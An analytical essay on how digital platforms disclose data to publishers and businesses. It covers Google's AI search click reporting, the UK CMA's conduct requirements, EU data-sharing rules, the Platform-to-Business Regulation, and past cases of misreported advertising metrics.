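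In July 2026 Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week and that Search as a whole sends billions every day. These figures are too vague to show what share of the clicks comes from AI features. If AI features send 2 billion a week and Search sends 5 billion a day, the share is about 6%. If they send 9 billion a week and 2 billion a day, it is about 64%. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q2* (2026) contrasts this with the report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave investors that month, which said revenue from Search and related services had risen 17% to $63.27 billion. Securities law requires Alphabet to report to investors, but Google had no similar duty to tell websites about clicks.

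Fox's claim also shows that Google had counted the clicks, since it could not otherwise have known there were billions. Search Console's totals already included them. Publishers had no reason to think Google lacked the data, so Dye's explanation for silence doesn't fit.

Until the end of August 2026, publishers had no control that removed their pages from AI features without affecting their ordinary results, so a publisher that assumed the worst about AI clicks could do little about it. Once the control arrived, publishers held off testing it until they had click data, so Google kept them in the AI features by not releasing that data. Abu-Fadel quotes Carly Steven of the Daily Mail, who said it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are". One switch covers all the AI features, which makes leaving a bigger step. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards,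 thinks Google aims to send just enough visitors for publishers to stay voluntarily. If he is right, Google has to publish click data only if publishers would otherwise leave.

### What the first figures showed

Google claims that half of sites have higher click-through rates in AI features than in Search overall. That figure gives a hobbyist's blog and a national newspaper equal weight, so it doesn't show the click-through rate for AI features as a whole.

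Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, looked at ten sites that together received about 250,000 clicks from 165 million AI impressions, a rate of 0.15%. But one site accounted for 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. Its rate works out at about 0.11%, compared with about 0.66% for the other nine together. Individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. Schwartz's own site had a rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% in Search overall, while other sites showed the reverse. When he polled people who work on search, somewhat more reported a lower rate in AI features than reported a higher one.

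*Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026), another check of ten sites, put the combined click-through rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode at less than half the rate for web search. Wilson-Beales had also found lower rates on most of his sites. These results are weaker evidence against AI features than they seem, because a later comparison, *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (Southern, 2026), found that AI features had lower rates than ordinary results across whole sites but higher rates on the same pages, for every type of page except homepages.

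Both findings can be true if AI features and ordinary results show different mixes of pages. Suppose a site gets 10,000 impressions in each. In ordinary results, 9,000 are for guides, which people click 1% of the time, and 1,000 are for the homepage, which they click 20% of the time. That makes 290 clicks, a rate of 2.9%. In AI features, 9,800 are for guides, clicked 1.5% of the time, and 200 are for the homepage, clicked 10% of the time. That makes 167 clicks, a rate of 1.7%. The AI rate is much lower overall, although the guides do better there. The homepage may appear less often in AI features because people who search for a site by name mostly want its homepage, and Google has less reason to write them a summary.

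News publishers have further reasons for caution. Wilson-Beales notes that an AI Overview can include a Top Stories box, a row of headlines that people are used to clicking, and that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI report counts those links. A newspaper's healthy click-through rate in the AI report may therefore come partly from the box. He also found that in Discover, the feed of articles on Google's mobile app, AI features made up a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks.

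By its own account, Google could have shown half of the sites a flattering figure much earlier. But it would have had to show the other half an unflattering one, or let them work out why they had no report. A statement about the whole web avoids that problem, which may be part of its appeal to Google.

### What the reports leave out

The click reports still don't show the visits a site loses to the summaries. A site with an excellent AI click-through rate could have lost as much as the 40% that Agarwal and Sen measured.

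Google is unlikely to volunteer an estimate of the visits a publisher has lost. Publishers knew that Google was counting clicks, but they can only assume that it has measured lost visits, and they can't be sure that it has an estimate for their particular site. Google's silence could mean that the estimate is unfavorable or that it doesn't exist, as in Dye's model.

Publishers also don't know how much Google earns from their pages. Google's incentive is reversed here, because it wants them to think it earns little. Unravelling should still push Google to disclose if publishers can name a price. If a publisher's guides could be worth up to 100 to Google but were worth only 20, Google would gain by proving it, because a publisher that saw no proof would assume 100 and ask for that. But most publishers can't name a price, so Google loses nothing by leaving them to guess.

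At launch, other software couldn't get the AI figures through Search Console's API, according to Wilson-Beales, so publishers had to read them on the screen or export them by hand. In June, Google warned on its help page that values missing from the report would appear as zeros in the downloaded file. An editor could therefore mistake missing data for a lack of readers. Small sites may not get a report at all, because Google shows one only where there is enough data, as John Mueller of Google explained in an update to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*.

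### Why the clicks came when they did

The British rule is the obvious explanation for when Google published its AI click data. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that Google had nothing to announce on 2 November. Google published the data on 1 December, two days before it had to give them to British publishers. When it announced its opt-out control in June, it named the CMA among the regulators it was talking to, and it tested the control first with site owners in the UK.

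The rule does not explain why Google published the figures worldwide. As late as 10 November, Google hadn't confirmed that anyone outside the UK would get them. *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026) presented the figures as a way for creators, brands and publishers to reach more people. That may be sincere, but there are other reasons to release them everywhere. Running one version of Search Console is simpler than running two, and Radsch lists the European Commission and the competition authorities of Brazil and India among those examining Google's AI search. Google had also promised the opt-out control worldwide, as *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported in June. That control would let publishers elsewhere leave too, so Google had more reason to show them what they would be giving up.

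Engineering probably accounts for some of the delay. Google has to attribute each click to a feature, decide how to count repeated links and test the result on millions of sites. In June it gave this as its reason for starting with a subset of websites. That work could easily take the six months from June to December. It is less likely to explain the delay since May 2024, because Google had already included the clicks in its totals and could describe them in billions by July 2026. In *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report*, published on 29 November, Schwartz cited an anonymous source who said that the click data would arrive within weeks. He guessed that Google would start with a small group of users, but it began a worldwide release two days later.

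Google's argument to the CMA that combined figures are more stable is an even weaker explanation for omitting clicks. It is a reason to add AI Overviews and AI Mode together, as the December report does, but not to publish the combined impressions without the combined clicks.

The rule most likely determined when Google published click data, which it might eventually have published anyway. We can't know how much later that would have been, but publishers making decisions in 2025 needed the figures that year. For more than two years, publishers wanted data they knew Google had, and Google still didn't release it, contrary to what the unraveling argument predicts.

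### What other platforms volunteer

Microsoft has disclosed more in some ways, without any British duty to do so. Its *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview*, from February 2026, describes a report on how often Copilot, Bing's AI summaries and some partners' services cite a site, and which pages they cite. The report also lists a sample of grounding queries, the phrases the AI used to find the site's content.

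Microsoft's report suggests a partial answer to Google's privacy objection to showing individual queries, because a grounding query is a phrase the system searched for, not the full question somebody typed. A gardening site could learn that the system had searched for "clover lawn pet safe" without seeing a message about the user's dog and address. Some phrases might still contain personal details, so the platform would have to filter them. Google's query groups protect privacy better but are less useful to an editor choosing what to write.

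Bing's report had the opposite gap from Google's, showing queries but no clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Webmaster Tools AI Performance Report Beta* (2026) noted this in January, when Microsoft was still testing the report. The report also wasn't available through an API at launch, but Search Engine Roundtable quoted Microsoft's Fabrice Canel as saying that API access was on the company's list and that more data would follow in 2026.

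Microsoft offers more through Clarity, its free tool for analysing what visitors do on a website. According to Microsoft's *Understand Your Influence in AI Answers*, Clarity reports what percentage of a site's visits come from AI assistants and the site's "share of authority", meaning its share of all the citations in answers to queries for which it appeared. If those answers contained 1,000 citations and 200 went to the gardening site, its share would be 20%. The figure excludes every query for which the site didn't appear, so a site that AI systems cite for one obscure topic can score very well. The site must install Microsoft's tracking code to get the report, which lets Microsoft observe its visitors.

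Microsoft had commercial reasons to publish all this. It has far less of the search market than Google, and it wants publishers to join its content marketplace. It has also promoted the citation report to advertisers as a way to see where their brands appear in AI answers. Citations suit that purpose better than clicks, because a brand can value a mention that nobody clicks on. Companies tend to fill voluntary reports with numbers that help them, so a reader should check which obvious ones are missing.

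Seer Interactive's *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity give site owners neither people's prompts nor the grounding queries. Visitors from these assistants are sometimes easier to identify than those from AI Overviews, because a click on an assistant's own website can pass that website's address to the site being visited. A site can therefore count some of the visits that an assistant sends it, but not the answers that used its pages without sending anyone.

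Google tells advertisers more than merchants, who still had no AI click figures from it in July. When Google charges for an advertisement by the click, it has to report the clicks to justify the bill, and an advertiser that sees poor results can move its budget the next day. The gardening site doesn't charge Google for its pages and would lose readers if it withdrew them. Google tells the site less because the site can do less in response.

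Bing's missing click data now offers a test of whether disclosure spreads without a rule. The CMA's duties don't cover Microsoft, publishers know it can count the clicks, and they have Google's reports for comparison. If unravelling works between rival platforms, Microsoft should soon come under pressure to report the clicks.

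## Choosing what must be disclosed, to whom and in what detail

Once a regulator concludes that a platform will not disclose enough voluntarily, it has to choose which facts to demand, how finely to break them down and who should receive them. A figure that is too general will not affect anyone's decisions, while one that is too detailed may reveal what one person searched for or help competitors coordinate their prices.

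The CMA explained its choices at length when it imposed its publisher conduct requirement on 3 June 2026. A conduct requirement is a binding rule for a company with strategic market status, which the CMA gives to companies with substantial and entrenched market power and a strategically significant position in a digital activity. Google's search business has had this status since October 2025. The status doesn't imply that Google has broken competition law.

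### Three metrics and their purpose

The CMA's binding *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with their content in its AI search features. The notice doesn't name any metrics, but the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* list impressions, clicks and click-through rate. Google must give each publisher its own figures, separate from those for ordinary results, through an easily accessible tool such as Search Console.

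The notes only explain how the CMA interprets the rule, and Google may do something else if it can show that it still complies. This makes the list easy to update when Google replaces one feature with another. But a publisher that finds the figures insufficiently detailed has to argue about what "clear and detailed" means.

The CMA decided how much detail to require by asking what a publisher needs to know to decide whether to opt out. Publishers had asked for much more, including which types of query trigger an AI answer, whether a visitor is a person or a machine, and how AI features affect traffic compared with traditional search. The CMA kept to the level of detail in its draft.

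The opt-out test justifies some of these refusals. Knowing which queries trigger summaries would help an editor choose what to write next, but it would seldom settle whether to opt out.

The same test supports disclosing the effect on traffic, which click counts don't show. By the CMA's own standard, this figure most deserved to be on the list, and the decision gives no separate reason for omitting it. Google would have to estimate the figure by experiment rather than just count clicks, which makes it more expensive to produce and harder to trust, but no less relevant.

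The metrics are also less detailed than the choice they are meant to inform. Publishers will be able to withdraw individual pages by March 2027, but the notes specify only figures for each publisher. Google's reports break impressions down by page, though the rule doesn't clearly oblige Google to continue doing so. If a gardening site's lawn guides get plenty of clicks from AI answers and its plant lists get almost none, a single total would not show the difference.

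The CMA rejected separate crawlers for search and AI because they would cost more than better controls, though it thought they would work about as well. It cited figures showing that Googlebot, Google's main crawler, made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, so a second crawler of the same size could increase total crawling by up to half. Two publishers said this would barely affect their own servers. The CMA replied that small costs add up across all the sites in Google's index.

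### One set of figures for two features

Google preferred to show combined clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode, arguing that separate figures would be volatile. Suppose a site gets 900 clicks from AI Overviews and 100 from AI Mode in one month. The next month, Google steers more people into AI Mode, and the numbers are 600 and 400. The AI Overviews figure has fallen by a third and the AI Mode figure has quadrupled, but the site still got 1,000 clicks and its content hasn't changed.

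The total can mislead as well. Suppose people click on 1% of a site's impressions in AI Overviews and 0.4% of those in AI Mode. With 90,000 impressions in AI Overviews and 10,000 in AI Mode, the site gets 940 clicks. If the same 100,000 impressions are later split evenly, it gets 700. The combined click-through rate has dropped by about a quarter although neither rate has changed, and an editor who sees only the total may start rewriting guides that were performing as well as before.

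Google also told the CMA what causes the volatility, but the CMA removed that passage from the published decision as confidential, so publishers could not test the most important part of the argument.

The CMA's refusal to require separate figures is consistent with its opt-out test, because it had also decided against separate controls for the two features. A publisher that can only leave both features together has less use for separate figures. If the CMA lets publishers leave AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews, it will need to require separate figures too. Until then, Google could report what share of a site's AI impressions came from AI Mode. That would explain a fall like the one in the example without a second set of click figures.

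### A label instead of a quality score

A thousand clicks from people who leave at once are worth less than a hundred from people who subscribe. Google has its own measure, quality clicks, which Reid defined as clicks after which people don't quickly return to the results.

A reader who finds the right dose of weedkiller in five seconds and goes back got what they needed, but the visit doesn't count as a quality click. A site that makes it hard to leave by interfering with the browser's back button might score very well. Google has a policy against that trick, but publishing a score gives sites a reason to look for others.

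The CMA chose referral labels over a score from Google so that publishers could judge their AI visitors with their own analytics. It expected publishers to trust their own assessment more, and it thought a label would be less of a burden for Google than a new metric. It also accepted that revealing internal quality indicators carried a risk, but it removed its description of that risk from the published text.

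Suppose the gardening site gets 2,000 visits a month from ordinary results and 200 from AI answers, and a subscription is worth £30. Without labels, the owner sees 2,200 visits and 26 subscriptions, or about 35p a visit. With labels, she sees that 20 subscriptions came from ordinary results and 6 from AI answers, so an ordinary visit is worth 30p and an AI visit 90p. If she opted out of the AI features and lost all 200 visits, she would need 600 more ordinary visits to replace their value. She can't work this out from Google's dashboard, because it shows the total of 200 clicks but not which visitors made them. She should collect several months of data before acting on it, since the 6 subscriptions could easily have been 3 by chance.

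Labels suit sites with different aims. In *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, a response from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, Cooper and Arnao (2026) warned the CMA against designing its rule around the largest commercial publishers. Libraries, archives and research repositories also depend on Google but have nothing to sell. A library can use a label to see whether AI visitors open its catalogue, which a score based on purchases would not show.

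### What Google may keep back

Google must also publish what the CMA calls Explanatory Information about how it uses publishers' content for training and grounding, and about what its controls do. Google feared that this would force it to reveal to competitors how its AI services work. The CMA allowed Google to leave out commercial information if disclosing it might significantly harm Google's legitimate business interests.

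A company could use an exception like that to withhold almost anything, so the CMA limited it. Google has to tell the CMA what it has left out and why. It can't justify an omission just because publishers might opt out if they knew, or because it doesn't disclose the information today. Ruling out the opt-out argument is more important, because although Google does lose something if an explanation drives publishers away, the purpose of the rule is to let publishers make that decision informed.

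The CMA made one concession to reduce the compliance burden. The draft would have required a list of every product that each control covers, and Google would have had to revise it constantly. The final version requires a general description of the services covered, which includes new products automatically.

Cooper and Arnao had a deeper objection to describing AI techniques at all. Publishers can't observe training or grounding, and the draft defined neither. They asked, for example, whether a control over grounding would still apply if the system fetched a page for one answer, then stored it and reused it for later ones. They preferred to base rules on outcomes that publishers can see, such as whether Google quotes their text word for word or links to the source.

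The final rule specifies that training includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but it still doesn't define grounding. A rule-maker could reduce the problem by listing questions the explanation must answer, including the one about stored pages. Publishers would still have to trust the answers, whereas the gardening site can check an outcome by searching for its own guides. But outcomes don't reveal every use, because an article used in training may leave no visible trace in any answer. Cooper and Arnao accept that it is an open question whether publishers can have meaningful control over such uses.

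### Accuracy figures that only Google would publish

The draft also required Google to measure how factually accurate its AI answers are and report the results. Google objected, and the CMA dropped the requirement. Google still has to explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure accuracy.

The CMA's main reason was that only Google would have to publish the figures. If Google reported that 4% of its answers contained a mistake, and a rival with 7% reported nothing, people might conclude that Google was less accurate. The CMA had also seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services.

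Google also complained of unequal treatment over click quality, and the click-count requirement likewise applies only to Google. But customers might well choose a search engine by its error rate, while they don't choose one by how many clicks it sends to gardening sites. If the public will use a figure to compare rivals, a regulator should require it from all or none, but the CMA can impose conduct requirements only on companies it has designated.

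It could instead have collected Google's error rates in confidence, or made Google tell each publisher how often it had corrected answers that cited that publisher's pages. A newspaper whose name appears beside an invented quotation cares more about its own case than about Google's average, and nobody could compile a league table from private counts.

### Disclosing methods and plans

A business can see from its numbers what happened last month, but not that the platform is about to change how it works. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, addresses this by requiring Google to explain how it ranks unpaid results, including those in AI features, and to give notice of material changes. Google has until 17 December to comply.

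The hardest part was deciding which changes count, since Google adjusts its ranking all the time. The CMA settled on two kinds.

| Kind of change | Meaning | Example | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Publishers can do something to avoid or reduce the effect on their ranking | The policy against interfering with the back button | 30 business days |
| Significant and explainable | Rankings may shift a lot, and Google can explain what is changing and why | BERT, a language model that Google introduced to understand searches better | 15 business days |

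Google doesn't have to disclose minor everyday improvements, and it can also withhold commercial secrets and anything that would help people manipulate the results. The objection that disclosure helps sites game the rankings is strongest here, because ranking relies partly on indirect signs of quality. If sites knew exactly which signs Google uses, they could imitate them without improving their pages, and the signs would stop being useful. Knowing that Google penalises back-button tricks, however, leads sites to stop using them, which is what Google wants. So a platform can safely publish rules about behaviour, but not the formula it uses to estimate quality.

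Some publishers wanted three to six months' notice of major changes. Google argued that long delays would expose users to spam and malware for longer, and that publishers need less warning if they can't do anything about a change. The CMA largely agreed, which is why the second notice period is half as long. But a business can prepare for a change that it can't prevent. A garden centre that learns in February that rankings will shift before the spring rush can set money aside for advertisements or put off hiring, though three weeks isn't long to do that. The CMA recognises this problem and encourages Google in its decision to give more notice of changes with a wider impact, but it left this out of the rule and the notes.

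The requirement also gives publishers somewhere to send complaints. If at least 50 different publishers report problems with a material change within 30 business days of its full release in the UK, Google has to notify the CMA. The draft would have made Google study whether its policies were harming markets, but Google objected, and the CMA agreed that the CMA was better placed to do this. The threshold of 50, which Google proposed, keeps out trivial complaints but could also exclude serious ones from small trades. For example, if only 30 websites reviewed beekeeping equipment and a change ruined them all, their complaints alone couldn't trigger the notification.

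### The business, the regulator or a group

The risk of disclosing a figure depends on who receives it. Sending a business its own figures carries the least risk, because the business learns nothing about its competitors. The main danger is to users' privacy, and grouping rare queries removes most of that danger. Disclosing results also creates less risk of gaming than disclosing formulas. The CMA even expects publishers to use their figures to improve their performance in AI answers.

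Some facts are too sensitive to send to businesses. If Google told each site how much advertising it sold around answers on lawn care, Google's rivals would soon learn its income by topic. A regulator can receive such figures in confidence. The CMA has legal powers to demand information, and it requires detailed compliance reports from Google. It also learns when Google relies on an exemption in the fair-ranking rule. The exemption lets Google rank a new search feature of its own for up to six months without applying the same criteria to rival products.

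Publishers benefit from a confidential figure only if the regulator acts on it, and they cannot challenge evidence that they are not allowed to see. The missing explanation of volatile click figures is an example. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a summary of each confidential argument, or by letting outside advisers read the argument under a duty of confidence.

A collecting society licenses work on behalf of many owners and shares out the fees, as happens with music played in shops. It could receive figures for all its members without showing any member another's. This would help when a loss to the platform appears only at the level of a group. Google might lose nothing if one gardening site withdrew, but £400,000 a year if 40 did. An accurate figure of zero would be useless to each site, but a society could negotiate over the £400,000. Pooling also makes experiments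 more reliable, because 40 small sites together may have enough clicks to show an effect that none could detect alone. However, the society could set a common price for publishers that would otherwise compete, so it needs legal permission and supervision.

### Data for rival search engines

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission also ordered Google to share data with its competitors under the Digital Markets Act, according to *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (Stan, 2026). The order applies Article 6(11) and covers which results Google ranked, what people searched for, what they saw and what they clicked. It takes effect in January 2027, according to *Europe requires Google to share data* (Davison, 2026). Both search engines and AI chatbots can qualify for the data. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that those that qualify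 will get daily records for up to five years at prices based on cost, with the searcher's location narrowed to a region used in EU statistics.

In the United States, Judge Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data.

Neither order gives publishers any figures. Publishers might benefit indirectly if a better rival becomes a real alternative to Google or starts bidding for their content. That could take years, and it helps only if people switch, so sharing data with rivals can't replace reporting to publishers.

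The privacy problem is most serious when data is shared with rivals, because the data consists of individual searches. Google wanted a filter that would have removed more than 90% of distinct queries, and the Commission rejected it. A filter can remove that many because most distinct queries are rare. Suppose people make 1,000 searches, 600 using the same 50 common phrases and 400 each using a phrase nobody else typed. Dropping the one-off phrases removes 400 of the 450 distinct queries, or 89%, even though 60% of searches survive. The rival is left with easy searches that it could probably answer already, but the rare phrases are also the most likely to contain a name or an address.

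The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commented on the Commission's proposal before the final decision. Its chair, Talus (2026), pointed out that Article 6(11) requires Google to anonymise only the person who made the search. If someone searches for a neighbour's name and an illness, anonymising the searcher leaves the neighbour identifiable. Ordinary data protection law still protects the neighbour, and the companies receiving the data must comply with it too. The board also warned that the same measures might not be enough in other cases, so a regulator elsewhere shouldn't simply copy them.

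Britain has chosen a milder form of sharing for now. Under a second requirement of 17 June, the CMA made Google let users send their own search data to companies they choose, such as rewards schemes. Users' consent makes this easier to defend, but it covers only the data of people who take part. Cooper and Arnao add that businesses have struggled to process data they receive this way.

### When publishing prices raises them

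A publisher negotiating a licence would like to know what others were paid. Strikes become rarer once related negotiations have revealed information, according to the evidence discussed earlier, which suggests that knowing these fees could help both sides reach a deal. A rule might therefore require platforms to publish every fee.

In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping that customers would shop around and push prices down. Albaek, Mollgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for those grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise, and concluded that publication had made firms compete less fiercely on price.

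Firms had used secret discounts to win customers. Once every firm could see a discount, rivals could match it immediately, so it won little business and cost the firm money on every sale. Concrete has to arrive before it sets, so few firms can supply any one area, and those few are easy to monitor. One case in one industry can't show how often this happens, but it fits the theory well.

AI licensing resembles the concrete market in reverse. Many publishers sell to a few large platforms, so the danger is that disclosing fees would lower them. Suppose a platform pays 50 similar publishers £100,000 a year each, and considers paying one of them £120,000 to keep it from signing with a rival. If the fee is secret, the extra cost is £20,000. If the platform has to publish the fee, the other 49 may ask for the same, which would raise the extra cost to £1 million. The platform will then probably let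 the publisher go, and the rival, which faces the same problem, has less reason to offer more.

Publishing averages reduces this risk. For years the US antitrust agencies told healthcare firms that they were unlikely to object to a price survey if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each figure combined prices from at least five firms, none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew that guidance as outdated in 2023, so meeting its conditions no longer guarantees that a survey is safe. The conditions are still a reasonable starting point for publishing a range of licence fees. A regulator or collecting society could receive the individual fees in confidence.

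Disclosing usage figures carries less of this risk than disclosing prices, because Microsoft can't work out what Google paid a newspaper from how often Google cited it.

### The smallest disclosure that closes each gap

The table pairs each of the four kinds of missing information with the narrowest disclosure likely to help. To show the platform's gain, a yearly total for a group of similar businesses is enough for an arbiter or a society to start negotiating, and it reveals far less than income from individual queries would. To judge its fallback if it leaves, a business needs only the result of the experiment, expressed as a range. A report that leaving would change a site's clicks by "between 3% fewer and 9% more" identifies no user and reveals nothing about the ranking formula.

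| What the business lacks | Least intrusive disclosure | Who should receive it | Main side effect, and how to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform gains from it | Yearly income from answers or services that relied on a group of similar businesses | A regulator or arbiter in confidence, or a supervised collecting society | Rivals could learn the platform's margins, so publish nothing below group level |
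| Its own fallback | The estimated effect of leaving, as a range, from a test that omits the business from a random share of answers | That business, or a group average for those too small to measure | The tests cost money, so run them yearly and only above a minimum size |
| How much the platform delivers, and how good it is | For websites, impressions, clicks and labelled visits. For software firms, a signed receipt for each request | That business | Rare queries can identify users, so group them |
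| The platform's plans | Dates and reasons for changes it has already decided on, including the retirement of models | Everyone at the same time | People could game the changes, so leave out formulas and allow urgent fixes without notice |

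## Checking that the disclosed figures are true and the rule is obeyed

A publisher that receives every figure in that table still has to trust the platform's counts. Counts can be wrong by accident, and a platform that earns more when its partners overestimate what they are getting has little reason to correct them quickly. The best evidence of this problem comes from online advertising, because advertisers have long spent money based on platforms' own figures.

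### How false figures and hidden rules came to light

Facebook used to tell advertisers how long people watched their videos on average. It defined the average as total viewing time divided by the number of people who had played the video, but it divided by only the number who had watched for at least three seconds. Suppose 100 people play a video, 40 leave after one second and 60 watch for ten. They watch for a total of 640 seconds, so the average is 6.4 seconds, but Facebook would have reported 10.7. The percentage error depends only on the share of people who leave within three seconds. Facebook told the advertising group Publicis that it had probably overstated viewing times by 60% to 80%, which implies that roughly four in ten people left that early.

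The mistake had lasted about two years when The Wall Street Journal reported it in September 2016, after Facebook had posted a notice to advertisers. Facebook pointed out that the mistake had not affected anyone's bill, but advertisers had been using the number to decide how much video to buy. Some sued, citing internal records to allege that Facebook had known for more than a year and that the true overstatement was between 150% and 900%. Facebook denied this and settled in 2019 for $40 million, equal to about five hours of its revenue that year.

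The second case concerned "potential reach", Facebook's estimate of how many people an advertisement could reach. In 2017 the analyst Brian Wieser noticed that Facebook was telling advertisers they could reach 41 million Americans aged 18 to 24, when the census counted only 31 million. Advertisers sued the following year, arguing that Facebook had presented a count of accounts as a count of people. Documents from the suit showed that a product manager had proposed a correction and, when colleagues objected to the lost revenue, had called it "revenue we should have never made". Meta, Facebook's owner, disputes the claims. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal against a ruling that let advertisers sue for damages as a class.

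Google's case involved hidden rules rather than a wrong number. Google ran the software publishers used to sell ad space, the exchange that auctioned it, and a tool advertisers used to bid. Google told publishers the exchange ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A group of states led by Texas alleged in a 2020 lawsuit that a secret program called Project Bernanke, begun in 2013, had changed these rules.

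By the states' account, the program worked roughly as follows. Suppose two of Google's advertisers bid £10 and £8 for a thousand showings, and an advertiser using a rival tool bids £6. Ignoring Google's usual fee, the publisher should get £8. Google keeps the £8 bid out of the auction, so the publisher gets £6, but Google still charges the winner £8 and puts the other £2 in a pool. In the next auction, one of Google's advertisers bids £5 and the rival's customer bids £7. Google uses the £2 to win the auction for its own advertiser. Without the program, the rival's customer would have won and paid £5. The publisher makes £13 from the two auctions either way, but the rival loses a sale. If the auctions belong to different publishers, the first gets £2 less than it would have without the program, and the second gets £2 more.

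The public learned the details in April 2021, when Google filed a court document without properly blacking out the confidential parts. Google had internally estimated the program's 2013 revenue at $230 million. It said that the states had misdescribed the program and that using its own data to bid was not improper. In a separate case brought by the US Justice Department, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' advertising software and for ad exchanges. Her ruling rested mainly on Google's tying the two products together, rather than on secrecy as such.

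The company disclosed one of these problems itself, a comparison with the census revealed another, and the third came out through a lawsuit and a clerical error. No regular audit found any of them. Facebook agreed to audits by the Media Rating Council, an American industry body, in 2017. A census comparison won't work for AI search, because no public statistic sets an upper limit on how often Google can show a link to a gardening site.

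### Six years of the Platform-to-Business Regulation

The EU's first general disclosure rule for platforms, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, has applied since July 2020. Under Article 5, marketplaces, app stores and search engines must publish the main factors that decide their rankings and explain why some count for more than others. Article 7 requires them to describe any better treatment they give their own products. Article 9 covers data, and Article 11 requires all but small platforms to run an internal complaints system and publish figures on how it works.

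Article 9 only requires a platform to describe what data its business customers can get. A marketplace that gives sellers no data complies if its terms say so clearly. Websites get even less, because the articles on data and complaints cover only services that have contracts with the businesses they list. A search engine must explain its ranking factors to the gardening site, but it doesn't have to disclose anything about clicks.

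The European Commission's first review, in September 2023, found that the Regulation had not achieved its full effect. Many businesses didn't know their rights, many platforms had not fully complied, and enforcement differed between countries. The Regulation left penalties to the member states, and a seller with a few thousand euros at stake was unlikely to go to court over a disclosure missing from a platform's terms.

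In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* says the reason was overlap with newer laws, particularly the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle content. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands agree in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* that some provisions overlap, but say that full repeal would save businesses little and leave gaps. The Digital Markets Act binds only gatekeepers, so after repeal a medium-sized booking site could favour its own hotels without telling anyone. Complaints systems under the Digital Services Act deal with illegal content and breaches of a platform's terms, so they wouldn't help a seller whose problem is a technical fault or the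 platform's own breach.

The four governments also want to keep national enforcement. They report growing numbers of complaints, and some have received a notable number about rankings and self-preference. This suggests that the rule was starting to work, or at least that businesses had heard of it. But national authorities have less reach than the governments imply. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not use the Regulation to make platforms based in other member states register with Italy's communications regulator and report on their finances.

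Repeal would also create a problem for the Digital Markets Act, which takes its definition of a search engine from the P2B Regulation. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, argues that legislators would therefore have to amend the Digital Markets Act first, and that they need to do so anyway to adapt it to AI. The Commission's proposal postpones the problem by keeping the key definitions in force until the end of 2032, along with the articles on suspensions, complaints and enforcement.

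The member states' governments have moved towards saving some of the rules. In April 2026 the presidency of the EU Council, where the governments negotiate, proposed keeping the articles on terms and conditions, ranking, self-preference and enforcement indefinitely and phasing out others, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The June version, in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), added a review of the retained articles every three years. The governments agreed on a common position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

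Parliament has been slower. Its legal affairs committee (2026) also argued in a draft opinion that the newer laws do not fully replace the Regulation. Parliament's first draft report followed in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). By early December, divisions inside the EPP, the largest political group, had halted negotiations in Parliament, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv. The whole Regulation stays in force until Parliament and the governments agree.

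Article 9 is not on the April list of articles to keep, and the four governments don't ask to save it either, although they defend most of the others. This is hard to regret, because a duty to describe access to data does little for a business that needs the data itself.

### What the Digital Markets Act added

The Digital Markets Act went further by making gatekeepers hand over the data itself. Four of its duties, which took effect in March 2024, address the kinds of problems that came up at Facebook and Google.

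| Article | Who can ask | What the gatekeeper must supply, free of charge |
|---|---|---|
| 5(9) | Advertisers | Daily figures for each advertisement, showing what the advertiser paid, what the publisher received and how the gatekeeper worked out both |
| 5(10) | Publishers that carry the advertisements | The same information from the publisher's side |
| 6(8) | Advertisers and publishers | The gatekeeper's measuring tools, and the data needed to check its results independently |
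| 6(10) | Any business that uses the service to reach customers | Continuous, real-time data on its own trade and on its customers' dealings with it |

Businesses can authorise someone else to collect the data for them, which helps those without analysts. The first two duties would have exposed Project Bernanke if advertisers and publishers had both agreed to share their prices. In the first auction, the publisher would have seen that it received £6 of the £8 the advertiser paid.

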